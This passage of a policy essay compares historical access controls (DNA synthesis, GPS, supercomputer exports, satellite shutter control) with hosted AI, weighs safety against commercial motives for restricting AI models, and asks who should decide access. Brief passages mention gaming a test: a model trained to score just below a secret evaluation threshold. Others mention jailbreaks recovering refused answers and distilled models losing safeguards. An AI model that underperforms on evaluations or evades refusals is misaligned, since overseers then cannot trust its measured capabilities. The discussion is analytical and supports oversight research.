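Progress in ordinary computers did the most to weaken the system. In 1994 engineers working for NASA joined 16 cheap processors into a cluster named Beowulf, and others soon built much larger ones. Officials could not post a guard at every office computer, so they kept raising the speed above which an export needed a licence. For civilian customers in countries such as China, India and Russia, the limit rose about 27-fold, from 7 billion theoretical operations per second in 1996 to 190 billion by 2002.

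The United States still applied the underlying idea in October 2022, when it introduced broad new controls on China's access to advanced chips and on parts for Chinese supercomputers. By then the hard component to replace was the chip, which only a few factories could make.

### Shutter control

In 1994 President Clinton allowed American companies to sell detailed satellite images. Their licences let the government order them to stop collecting or distributing images when national security or foreign policy required it, a power known as shutter control. The government could apply it to one region for a limited time without restricting the rest of a company's business.

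The first of the new satellites, IKONOS, was launched in 1999 and took pictures in which each pixel covered about a metre of ground. When the war in Afghanistan began two years later, the government bought exclusive rights to IKONOS's images of the area instead of using shutter control, reportedly for about $1.9 million a month. This kept the pictures off the market and avoided a legal dispute, but it would become very expensive if many companies had pictures to sell.

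France had been selling satellite images since 1986, and Russia began offering quite detailed ones in 1992. An American order could not stop either country. Customers could also copy images they had bought, so such an order worked best before the satellite took the picture or the seller delivered it.

One American law took foreign competition into account from the start. In 1996 Congress barred American companies from selling satellite images of Israel more detailed than those available from foreign companies. The government set the limit at 2 metres per pixel. Because foreign images had improved, it changed the limit in 2020 to 0.4 metres, which allows 25 times as many pixels for the same area.

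The United States applied the same principle to all satellite licences that year. A company no longer has to accept shutter control as a standard condition if its images are much like those already on sale abroad, but companies with better images still do. Shutter control therefore covers less as foreign competitors catch up.

Cutting off a known customer is much easier. In March 2025 the US government briefly suspended Ukraine's accounts on a website it used to share commercial satellite images. It didn't need a shutter order because it had bought the images and ran the accounts.

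### Why some controls lasted

The table compares the five cases on the conditions that seem to have helped control last, and adds hosted AI.

| | Scarce physical bottleneck | Suppliers | Can the holder check users? | Legal backing | Ready substitute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic DNA | Machines and reagents, though benchtop machines are spreading | Dozens | Usually, through their institutions | US funding rules | Careless suppliers and older machines | Rules becoming stricter |
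| Genetic data | None once somebody has a copy | One holder for each collection | Identity and institution, but not always purpose | Contracts and privacy law | Few collections as large | Continues, with fewer downloads |
| Accurate GPS | Satellites | One | Only those with military keys | Full government ownership | Broadcast corrections | Public restriction ended in 2000 |
| Supercomputers | Specialised machines, until clusters spread | Very few at first | Yes, with guards and logs | Export law | Clusters of ordinary processors | Limits rose until most safeguards lapsed |
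| Satellite images | Satellites | A few American companies, then foreign ones | Direct customers only | Licences | Foreign images | Power survives in a narrower form |
| Hosted AI | Advanced chips, but none for copying weights | Few with the strongest models | Identity often, purpose rarely | Mostly contracts, with export law unsettled | Open-weight models after some months | Undecided |

GPS is the most useful example of how controlled access can fail. The US government owned every satellite, had no domestic competitor and needed nobody's permission to limit the accuracy of the civilian signal, but the limit failed because users could correct the signal with a radio and some arithmetic. Owning the source of a capability does little to restrict it if people can get the withheld part elsewhere.

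Control over genetic data can last without a physical bottleneck. The records are easy to copy, but UK Biobank spent years recruiting half a million volunteers, and a researcher couldn't quickly assemble a similar group. UK Biobank can also keep adding new data, so someone with an old download has a reason to stay on good terms with it, whereas someone who has downloaded an AI model may never need its developer again.

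Law helped most when it covered the whole market. The United States could punish Silicon Graphics but could not forbid people to build computer clusters, and it could restrict its own satellite companies but not French ones. The new DNA rules have the same weakness within the United States, since they cover only federally funded buyers.

These cases do not show which condition matters most, because the conditions tend to appear and disappear together. When a physical bottleneck weakens, more suppliers enter the market, and users find substitutes more easily. Governments also tend to give up legal powers that are no longer useful. Separating the effects would take many more cases.

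### How hosted AI compares

Advanced chips are a physical bottleneck for leading AI models, because training one and serving it to the public takes huge numbers of chips, and few companies have that many. But the finished model is a file, and running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the original. In that respect, a model's weights are more like UK Biobank's data than like a satellite.

The number of AI suppliers can also suddenly increase when a developer publishes a model's weights, because everyone who downloads them could supply the model to others. A careless DNA company can fill only the orders it receives, and a government can shut it down. A downloaded model also doesn't depend on consumable supplies like the reagents a benchtop synthesiser needs.

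AI developers can check a user's identity and employer about as well as a DNA company can, and they have similar trouble checking the user's purpose. They have less legal backing and rely mostly on their own terms of service, although US officials have sometimes decided which customers may use the strongest models. Hosted AI falls furthest short on the condition that users have no substitute. In early December 2026, open-weight models were only about three months behind the best public models in general ability, so restrictions on most abilities are likely to work only briefly.

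DNA screening is the closest of the five precedents, but screening DNA orders is easier than screening requests to a chatbot. A DNA company can compare an order with a list of known threats, whereas no list covers every harmful thing a person might ask a chatbot. The company can also spend a day or two investigating a suspicious order before shipping it. A chatbot's user expects an answer within seconds, and a programmer whose software sends thousands of requests could not wait for a person to review them.

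UK Biobank can add a check on everything that leaves its platform because most researchers need to take out only a small amount, such as a table of averages. The check has to recognise one kind of forbidden content, volunteers' individual records. An AI company's customers, by contrast, pay for the output itself and take out enormous amounts of it. A rival can distil a model from answers that each look ordinary.

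An AI host has a great advantage over the Pentagon because it receives each request and can treat users differently. It can also weaken one ability without degrading the whole service. Users can't recover a refused answer by applying a standard correction, although a jailbreak may have the same effect.

The buyer of an exported supercomputer kept it in its own building, so the seller's country had to rely on guards and logs to know what happened there. A developer that hosts an AI model keeps the machine and gives customers remote access, so it can stop a job at once. The two arrangements are much more alike when a developer installs a model in a customer's own data centre, as with Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks.

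Under shutter control, an official could name a region and a period, and a company could comply without losing its other customers. AI has no such natural boundaries. Exploit writing, for example, shares most of its skills with ordinary programming. When the Commerce Department tried to restrict access by foreign users in June 2026, Americans lost access to Fable 5 as well.

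## Safety practice or commercial advantage

DNA companies spend money on screening orders, and some have asked for regulation because their competitors don't. Hosting an AI model, by contrast, is an ordinary way to make money from software as well as a way to control how people use the model. *Structured access* acknowledges that OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons for its GPT-3 service. It also accepts that people may not trust a developer to decide who gets which abilities if the developer profits from selling them.

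The charge is that AI companies describe as safety measures restrictions they would want anyway for business reasons. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can:

- charge for every use
- see what customers want and build products to match
- refuse to serve rivals
- tell customers, investors and governments that it is acting responsibly.

These benefits do not prove that the safety reason is false. A pharmacist can profit from a rule that only pharmacists may sell a drug and still be right that the drug is dangerous.

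Some critics say safety is a pretext and the companies don't believe their own warnings. Others think the companies' worry is real but comes second to revenue, so a company would drop any restriction that became too expensive. It is also possible that the same restrictions serve both safety and profit now, but that the two goals will conflict later.

Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* argues that Anthropic believes the safety reasons it gives for its policies, and that those policies keep turning out to be good for business. It argues that such sincerity is more worrying than cynicism, because people who are sure of their good intentions can use them to justify almost anything.

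It is hard to tell which of these views is right from a company's ordinary behaviour. Suppose a developer withholds a model that can write computer viruses and sells access to 50 large companies at a high price. All the critics would have expected this, but they would disagree about what the developer would do if someone published an equally capable model, or if keeping the restriction cost it half its revenue.

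### GPT-3 and the Microsoft licence

OpenAI publicly acknowledged that it needed money. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, OpenAI wrote that the obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus". It planned to license some of its technology instead, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. TechTalks (2020) quoted this plan two months after OpenAI opened the GPT-3 API, and saw clear signs that OpenAI was becoming a product company.

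On 22 September 2020 Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3 for use in its own products. GeekWire reported that other companies could still use GPT-3 through the API, but that only Microsoft would get the model's code and the advances behind it. OpenAI (2020) left the word "exclusive" out of its announcement and told API customers that nothing would change for them. Neither company gave a safety reason for the deal.

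Three months earlier, OpenAI had said that releasing its models through an API felt "inherently safer" than publishing them. Giving the code to Microsoft is consistent with this, because one company under contract is much less likely to misuse a model than the whole internet is, and Microsoft already ran the computers on which OpenAI trained and hosted GPT-3. But the investment and the commercial partnership are a much better explanation than safety for why only Microsoft got the code.

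The theory that safety was a pretext for commercial advantage fits this case badly, because OpenAI had listed money first among its reasons for the API. OpenAI also used the control that hosting gave it. In its 2024 comment to the US government, it described working with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were abusing GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. If the hackers could have downloaded the models, they could have run them on their own machines without OpenAI knowing.

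Some work also served both safety and profit. Looking back on its first two years running the API, OpenAI wrote that basic safety research "offers significant benefits for the commercial utility of AI systems". A shop wants a chatbot that follows instructions and doesn't insult its customers, so making a model better behaved also makes it easier to sell.

### Terms against competing models

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, businesses may not use Claude "to build a competing product or service" or to train competing models, or help anyone else do so. Anthropic may suspend a customer if it reasonably believes the customer has broken this rule. OpenAI also bars business customers from using its models' outputs to develop competing ones, with limited exceptions.

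Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* gives both safety and commercial reasons against doing so. A model trained on Claude's answers won't have Claude's safeguards, and Anthropic can't monitor how people use it. The customer would also be using Anthropic's investment "to build direct competitors to our service".

The details of the rule fit the business reason better than the safety one. Customers may use Claude's answers to train tools that summarise documents or classify reviews as positive or negative, but not general-purpose chatbots or models for open-ended writing. A company that trained a small storytelling model on those answers would break the rule even if the stories were harmless. A rule based on danger would depend on what the new model could do and what safeguards it had. The two approaches do overlap, since a general chatbot can do more harm than a summariser.

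Andrew Ng, who once led the Google Brain research team, objects to such limits in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* (2026). He asks readers to imagine Microsoft barring people from using its tools to write competing software. The comparison is unfair to Anthropic in the case of distillation, because software written with Microsoft's tools doesn't acquire the tools' abilities, as a model trained on Claude's outputs can. It fits much better when a rival asks Claude to fix a bug in training code, which copies nothing from Claude but can still break Anthropic's terms.

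Anthropic's complaints about distillation by Chinese laboratories raise similar doubts. Fortune (2026) reported that the distillation campaigns targeted abilities that Anthropic considers key differentiators for Claude, such as coding and tool use. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that critics also call Anthropic an awkward messenger because it paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books. The lawsuit makes it harder to believe that Anthropic objects to copying on principle, though it has no bearing on whether distilled models are dangerous.

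Fable 5's hidden limit on building advanced language models also covered designing AI chips. Anthropic's safety reason was that, without the limit, it might speed up developers whose models would be as risky as its own but might lack comparable safeguards.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* separates two objections, one to Anthropic withholding the model's best abilities from AI research and the other to its hiding this. Anthropic apologised and began telling users when it passed a request to Opus 4.8, but it kept the limit on AI research, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*. It defended the limit partly by citing its terms against competing models and partly on national security grounds, saying a foreign adversary could use Claude to improve its chips.

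Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, noticed that Anthropic's limit applied to everyone except Anthropic, and suggested doing the opposite. If Anthropic wanted to slow the race to build more powerful AI, he wrote, it should stop using its own best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. Others could then catch up without the frontier moving. This would stop working once a rival took the lead, unless the rival accepted the same rule.

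*Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export* discusses the idea that a safety-focused laboratory with a lead has room to slow down when its models become dangerous. On that view, holding rivals back is itself a safety measure. But any laboratory that believes it is the most careful can make the same argument, whether or not it is right.

### Mythos, marketing and scarce computing power

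When Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, some sceptics suspected that it lacked the computing power to serve everybody. *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reports that the accusation had grown louder by May, partly because of Anthropic's reliability problems. Anthropic said that safety was its only reason. *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* (Adepu) reports that OpenAI told investors the delay was due to a lack of computing power.

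OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a different accusation. He called it "incredible marketing" to tell people you are about to drop a bomb on them and then offer to sell them a shelter for $100 million.

OpenAI competes with Anthropic, so it had an obvious interest in both explanations. Tech Brew noted that OpenAI released its own restricted security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, about a week after Mythos Preview. OpenAI may have seen a real danger as well, or it may have thought the marketing was worth copying.

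Anthropic's prices are consistent with a shortage of computing power. Mythos Preview was the most expensive major model, and Fable 5 cost less than half as much when it came out in June, according to Forrester. Subscribers could use Fable 5 as part of their plans only until 22 June, after which they needed usage credits. A company short of chips might set these prices and limits, but so might one that wanted more revenue. However, Anthropic also offered Project Glasswing's partners up to $100 million in free credits, which is hard to explain if its only aim was to sell scarce computing power.

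The chip shortage and the danger could both have been real. If Anthropic couldn't have served the public in April anyway, it gave up very little by withholding the model, and the decision is poor evidence of what it would do if it had enough chips. The warning could also have been both accurate and good advertising. Epoch AI's review found that Mythos Preview was a clear advance in writing exploits, so Anthropic did not invent the risk.

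Some customers suspect that developers will keep the best models for their own products. The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap* quotes the investor Martin Casado, who predicted in April that it was "only a matter of time" before this happened. Casado has an interest here because he sits on the board of Cursor, a coding company that both buys from Anthropic and competes with it. The Decoder also reports that Anthropic asked the design company Figma to be a partner for its new design tool, then expanded the tool until it competed directly with Figma's product, which led Figma to pull out.

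The Figma dispute shows that Anthropic is willing to compete with its own customers, which gives it a motive to offer them weaker models, but it doesn't show that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview for that reason. Two months later, Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale, though with filters.

In August 2026 the White House agreed a voluntary framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large companies, under which the government can review advanced models for up to 30 days before release. It did not publish the framework. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, smaller and open-source laboratories feared that customers would turn to "government-approved" closed models. Others thought that because the framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, it could help companies trying to catch up by putting fewer obstacles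 in their way.

This complaint is about a government process, so it is weak evidence of why any developer restricts its models. But it describes a way large companies could profit from safety rules, even if they sincerely support those rules.

### Restrictions that cost money

A company that used safety only as a pretext would be unlikely to give up much money for it. Anthropic gave up a lot of money in its dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. As Quiroz-Gutierrez explains, the "supply chain risk" label that followed limits the use of its products by military agencies and defence contractors. A reputation for having principles may attract other customers and staff, but it's hard to believe that Anthropic took this position for the money.

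Anthropic's exclusion of Chinese-controlled companies could cost it a lot of revenue, but it could also protect its business, because some of those companies might have distilled its models and become stronger competitors.

OpenAI has made a commitment that could lose it sales. In its 2024 comment, it said it would not deploy a model it rated a high or critical risk, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats, unless safeguards reduced the risk to medium. This is weaker evidence than a lost sale, because OpenAI rates its own models and the commitment doesn't affect sales until the company rates one too risky to deploy.

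The hardest choice would involve a model that was very useful to its buyers but endangered other people. Mythos Preview came close to this case, because many companies wanted it and Anthropic kept it from most of them.

Strict filters are weaker evidence of commercial sacrifice than they seem. An Anthropic executive admitted to Fortune (2026) that Fable 5 would block some harmless requests at first, which must have frustrated paying customers. But in the model's system card, which documents its safety, Anthropic said it had prioritized the classifiers' coverage over their precision "in order to launch Fable more quickly". The filters may have lost Anthropic some business each day, but they also let it start selling the model sooner.

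Many businesses disliked the 30-day data retention rule, though there seems to be no public figure for how many customers Anthropic lost over it. But Stratechery sees the data as a commercial asset, because data from real use is so valuable for improving models, and suspects that Anthropic will eventually train on it. Anthropic said it would not, and its commercial terms currently forbid it to train on business customers' content, though it can change those terms with 30 days' notice.

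Anthropic later let eligible customers go without retention until it had a system they could accept. That looks like putting revenue ahead of safety, at least for a few months. But Anthropic also spent money building the new system, which a company with no interest in catching misuse probably would not have done.

### Four tests of motive

The design of a restriction gives some clues about a company's motives, which its statements can't settle. The table applies four tests to two decisions by OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back a model, and to two limits Anthropic placed on rivals.

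| | Does it follow the hazard or the competitor? | Does it end when free equivalents exist? | Do rivals and critics get equal access? | Can outsiders check the reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's private weights | Hazard in part, but Microsoft got the code | No | To the API, if approved, but not to the code | Partly |
| Limited release of Mythos Preview | Mostly the hazard | Too early to tell | Some did, but Anthropic chose them | Yes for hacking ability, no for computing power |
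| Ban on training competing models | Mostly the competitor | No | No | Partly |
| Fable 5's limit on AI development | Both | Unclear | No | Hardly |

A limit meant to prevent harm should apply to anyone who could cause that harm, and not to competitors who couldn't. Anthropic's limits on access to Mythos Preview meet this test fairly well. The launch partners included Google and Microsoft, which both develop competing AI models, and Anthropic had a good reason to include them because so many people use their software.

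The safety case for Fable 5's limit on AI development is weaker. Anthropic assessed whether the same underlying model could dramatically accelerate AI research and concluded that it had not reached the company's risk threshold. Anthropic had seen no sustained doubling in the pace of its own progress due to AI. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export* gives estimates of how much the model sped up Anthropic's research, from 1.55 times to about 4 times, the higher figure being an informal guess by employees. Anthropic therefore limited everyone else because of a risk it judged low enough to keep using the model itself.

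A cautious company might still set limits before a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic did this in biology, where it restricted Fable 5 although it thought the model fell short of the company's threshold for helping to create new weapons. But it also opened a programme that exempted vetted life scientists, and it kept that exception when it released Fable 5.1 in September. It doesn't seem to have offered a similar exception to rival laboratories with good safeguards, even though its stated reason would support one.

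If anyone can download a model with the same ability, a restriction protects very few people, and a company that keeps the restriction may have another reason. OpenAI published the full weights of GPT-2, which it wasn't selling, after nine months, when it had seen no significant misuse. It appears never to have published the weights of GPT-3, which it did sell, although far more capable models such as Llama 3.1 have been free to download for years. This difference fits a commercial motive, but OpenAI may simply have seen no point in publishing an obsolete model.

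The ban on training competing models has no end date and applies regardless of what other models are available. It is too early to judge the restriction on Mythos. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the first open-weight model with about the same hacking ability as Mythos, came out in November 2026, and a month later Anthropic still limited exploit writing to vetted users. If Anthropic keeps that limit for another year while free models do the same work, safety will be a much weaker explanation for it.

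A company can also fail this test for reasons unrelated to profit. In June, Anthropic added a new filter to Fable 5 to try to satisfy a government that had shut the model down, even though many less capable models could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do.

A company that sincerely restricts access for safety reasons should be willing to let sceptics test its claims. OpenAI gave early access to GPT-3 to the Middlebury Institute, whose researchers had used GPT-2 to generate extremist propaganda and could be expected to find problems. The maintainer of curl received Mythos Preview's findings about his program and was free to say publicly that he saw no improvement over earlier tools. These are good signs, although each company still chose who got access.

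A developer that gave competitors its model's code would soon have nothing to sell, so its refusal to share the code doesn't show much about its view of safety. Refusing a rival a service that it sells to similar customers who don't compete with it is stronger evidence of a commercial motive.

Outsiders can test whether a model writes working exploits, as AISI and Epoch AI have done. They could also test Anthropic's claim that models trained on Claude's answers lose Claude's safeguards, by training one and seeing what it refuses. They can't easily check how many chips Anthropic had free in April, though an auditor with access to the company's records could. Measuring how much Fable 5 would have helped a rival would require an experiment with two research teams, only one of which had the model.

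By these tests, the restriction on Mythos Preview looks like a genuine safety measure that probably also helped the business. The ban on training competing models looks mainly commercial, with a secondary safety benefit. The restriction on GPT-3 falls between the two. Fable 5's limit on AI development is the hardest to judge, because Anthropic's safety argument and its commercial interest both favour slowing its competitors.

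### Whether motive matters

One could argue that people should judge each restriction by its effects, such as how much harm it prevents and how many legitimate users it blocks, rather than by the company's motives. A filter that stops someone from learning how to make nerve gas protects people equally well whether the company installed it out of conscience or to impress investors, and a sincere company can still make bad rules.

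This is a good way to judge a restriction that already exists. Anthropic's ban on training competing models may keep some poorly safeguarded chatbots off the market, even if the company wrote the rule to protect its revenue. A hospital security team that couldn't use Fable 5 during an attack would be no better off if Anthropic's motives were sincere.

But a company's motive is a better guide than the effects so far to what it will do when safety and profit conflict. The sums at stake are growing quickly. The Decoder reported in June that Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen fivefold in five months to nearly $50 billion, and the company filed confidentially that month to sell shares to the public. The sales it has given up for safety so far are probably small compared with that revenue.

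A company that puts safety first and one that puts revenue first could have the same filters, vetted tiers and terms of service. Suppose each discovers that the model earning most of its revenue helps people build biological weapons. Nobody else knows, customers are happy, and no government has ordered a shutdown. The company that puts safety first would withdraw the model, while the other would be tempted to keep selling it and look for a cheaper fix.

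## Who should decide on access

Under structured access, the company that hosts a model decides who gets which abilities. Shevlane says an "obvious criticism" of this approach is that it centralises power in developers' hands. The company may decide badly, and it may not have to explain itself to the people it turns away. Outsiders also cannot be sure what it will do when safety and profit conflict, which is one reason to doubt that companies should control access at all.

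In *Structured access*, Shevlane suggests other bodies that could decide on access in place of developers. He doesn't argue that developers should keep this power, but he doubts that publishing models would spread power any better.

### Does open release spread power?

Shevlane borrows the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's distinction between a freedom to act and a power over how other people act. Suppose a company publishes the weights of a face recognition model. A shopkeeper can now run it on her security camera, and a stalker can run it on photographs of strangers. Both have gained a freedom, but the stalker's victim has gained no power over what the stalker does.

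Advocates of open models can reply that this freedom is valuable because nobody can take it away. When American models refused to help Hugging Face investigate a hack, the company used an open-weight model without asking permission. Customers who can leave also have some influence over how a host treats them. This is a good reply for people who use the model, but it doesn't help people harmed by someone else's use of it, such as the stalker's victim.

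Hosting alone doesn't give the victim a say either, because the host makes the rules. Shevlane accepts this, and thinks the only way to share the host's power is to make structured access part of a wider system of governance.

"Democratising" AI may mean letting many people use it, or letting its users jointly influence how developers design and deploy it. Shevlane thinks joint influence is closer to what democracy means in politics. Open release can let more people use AI while undermining attempts to make decisions about it together.

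Open release doesn't prevent all joint decisions, though. Shevlane himself mentions American cities that banned the police from using face recognition, and such a ban applies no matter who holds the software. A community can also govern its own copy of a model. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, Singapore's national AI programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen models. With the weights, Singaporeans can decide which languages to add and which answers to filter, while Claude's customers have to accept Anthropic's choices. But Singapore can't control a fraudster abroad who downloads the same model. Open weights therefore work well for decisions that mainly affect the group making them, and hosting works better when the harm falls on outsiders.

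Shevlane also doubts that wide availability makes people more equal. Handcuffs help police officers make arrests because the law permits officers to use them, so selling handcuffs to everyone wouldn't spread the power of arrest. Similarly, an employee wouldn't be allowed to use AI surveillance software on her boss.

He calls the handcuffs comparison crude, and it fits some uses of AI much better than others. Surveillance at work requires authority over the people being watched, but a student learning chemistry from a model doesn't need authority over anyone. Restricting access can also favour the powerful more directly than openness does. Apple, Google and JPMorganChase were among the first to get Mythos Preview, while an independent researcher had little chance of joining them.

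Shevlane suggests that a host could refuse to serve governments that want AI for political repression. This is an advantage over open release, but it works best against foreign governments. A host's own government can threaten its contracts, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed.

Shevlane's replies weaken the claim that openness would solve the problem of concentrated power, but they don't show that the developer should make the final decision about access.

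### The developer alone

A developer knows its model better than anyone else and can see how people use it, so it can judge the technical risk well. It knows less about which hospitals or power companies are most at risk of attack. It also writes the rules, applies them and decides whether to hear appeals. In August, OpenAI did not hear appeals from people who failed its identity checks for Daybreak.

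RUSI accepts that tiers of access can be reasonable, but asks who sets them, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are denied access. It reports that some security researchers don't understand what kind of access developers have given them.

Politics still affects decisions about access when developers make them. Without a common standard, each company has to negotiate with the government alone. A company that the government has just labelled a supply chain risk, as it did Anthropic, has little leverage to refuse a request.

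### An independent hub

Shevlane proposes a "GitHub for structured access", named after the website where programmers share code. Experts at this shared hosting service, meant for laboratories that can't afford their own, would also decide who could use each model and would monitor compliance.

A hub that didn't profit from selling access would have less reason to favour rich customers. It could apply the same rules to every developer's models, and applicants would need to prove their identity only once. But leading developers would probably be reluctant to hand over their weights, and a hub that held them all would be a very attractive target for thieves. Such a hub would also concentrate power even more than separate developers do.

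The hub could avoid some of these problems by vetting users and hearing appeals without hosting any models. The US government already uses a somewhat similar body for software flaws, the Software Engineering Institute, a Pentagon-sponsored research centre run by Carnegie Mellon University. Since 2020 the institute has operated a platform through which people can report flaws to software makers. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explains that such centres must be free of conflicts of interest and generally may not compete with private companies, so that companies can trust them with secrets.

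Such a centre must also disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. A company in a dispute with the Pentagon, or a hospital in a country the Pentagon distrusts, might not regard a Pentagon-sponsored centre as neutral. A hub would need money from several sources to avoid this problem.

### Regulators with published rules

Shevlane compares AI developers to shops that sell alcohol, where the government sets the minimum age and the shop checks the customer. A government could similarly decide which AI abilities developers may offer and to whom, while developers check that users qualify. Shevlane adds that independent civil society bodies could set these standards instead.

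The European Union has gone furthest towards regulating leading models by published law. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents about a general-purpose model, evaluate it, and appoint independent experts to help. Since 2 August 2026, it has also been able to restrict a model's access to the market and fine the provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). Companies can read the law in advance and challenge the Commission's decisions in court.

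The Act doesn't give the Commission the job of choosing customers, so it wouldn't help a penetration tester whom Anthropic had turned down. According to RUSI, the EU's accompanying code of practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" without defining the term, and developers are reluctant to open their models to an office that also regulates them.

The United States has no equivalent law. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a bill that would require developers to have certain models evaluated before deployment, and a separate draft that would set out security testing for the most advanced ones. Neither seems to have become law. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that the law doesn't define the duties of CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, either.

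### How the US government came to vet customers

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the government's order against Fable 5. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the full text. It set up a voluntary process:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability.
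2. The developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The executive order rules out any mandatory licence. According to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, developers keep control over when they release a model, and the government gets no veto. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

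RUSI asks whether 30 days is the minimum a security review needs or just the period both sides could accept. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an account by the lobbying firm BGR, suggests it was a compromise. A draft in May allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14.

On 26 June OpenAI began offering GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers whom the government had individually approved, according to The Next Web (2026). Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI sent names to the government and received feedback. OpenAI accepted this as a short-term step, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders.

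On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for a broad launch. GPT-5.6 came out the next day, ending a restriction that had lasted 13 days. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, saw the green light as formalising government approval for public releases.

On 14 July, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate finding and repairing software flaws. Later that week, sources told CNBC that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for their lists of partners in Glasswing and Daybreak (summarised in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). One source said Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of these approvals. A White House official told CNBC that the government did not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies took part voluntarily.

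K&L Gates treats Gold Eagle as separate from the process for giving the government early access to models. Both accounts could be accurate if officials were approving customers informally, but then outsiders could not check how they did it.

On 4 August the administration showed a draft of its review framework to companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, but did not plan to publish it. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Fortune (2026) reported that the public did not know which models the framework covered, what the thresholds were, or who the trusted partners were.

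Stan (2026), *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that by September a coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed on 10 September that the White House still hadn't published it, and there is no sign that it has since. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported that companies were eager to become trusted partners but confused about how the programme worked.

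On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*), but the White House was also considering giving the accord legal force (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

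According to Open Magazine, the accord provides for both internal and external audits. An outside auditor might catch a company that ignores its own access rules, but a customer the government rejects would still have nowhere to appeal.

### The case for state involvement

When a model helps criminals attack a hospital, the patients suffer, and most of them are not the developer's customers. A government is responsible for protecting them, and voters can remove it if it fails to. It can also hold every developer to the same rules, so that a cautious company doesn't lose business to a careless one. Joshua Saxe, formerly Meta's senior technical expert on AI security, wants government testing standards because he thinks people should treat the leading models as dangerous materials.

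A government also knows things that companies don't. In Gold's *‘It feels like early COVID’*, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, gives the example of testing whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. A developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to score just below the threshold, which is a reason to keep some of the tests secret.

Officials can also help defenders that companies might overlook. The June order directs the government to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the most advanced models where appropriate. Glasswing's first partners included few such organisations.

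The leading companies have accepted some role for the state. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the June order, and that OpenAI's Chris Lehane said "democratic institutions" should continue to develop safety frameworks. Some people in Washington defend informal arrangements because rules written now could soon be out of date. A 13-day delay for GPT-5.6 is a small drawback if the review catches a serious danger.

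### The case against

Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the result "a backdoor licensing regime", because the government was using existing legal powers to do what a licensing law would do openly. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, complained that the system was informal and had no consistent rules. According to Roytburg and Nolan, critics worry that without published criteria or an appeal process, officials can discriminate between companies and the losers have no legal recourse.

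Even when a process is voluntary, the law firm HSF Kramer warns that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky for a developer not to take part. An informal request is also harder to challenge than a formal order. After the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, the company sued, and a federal court ruled that the government must remove the label, although a related case was still pending when Gold wrote. A customer not on the list for GPT-5.6 Sol had no comparable decision to challenge.

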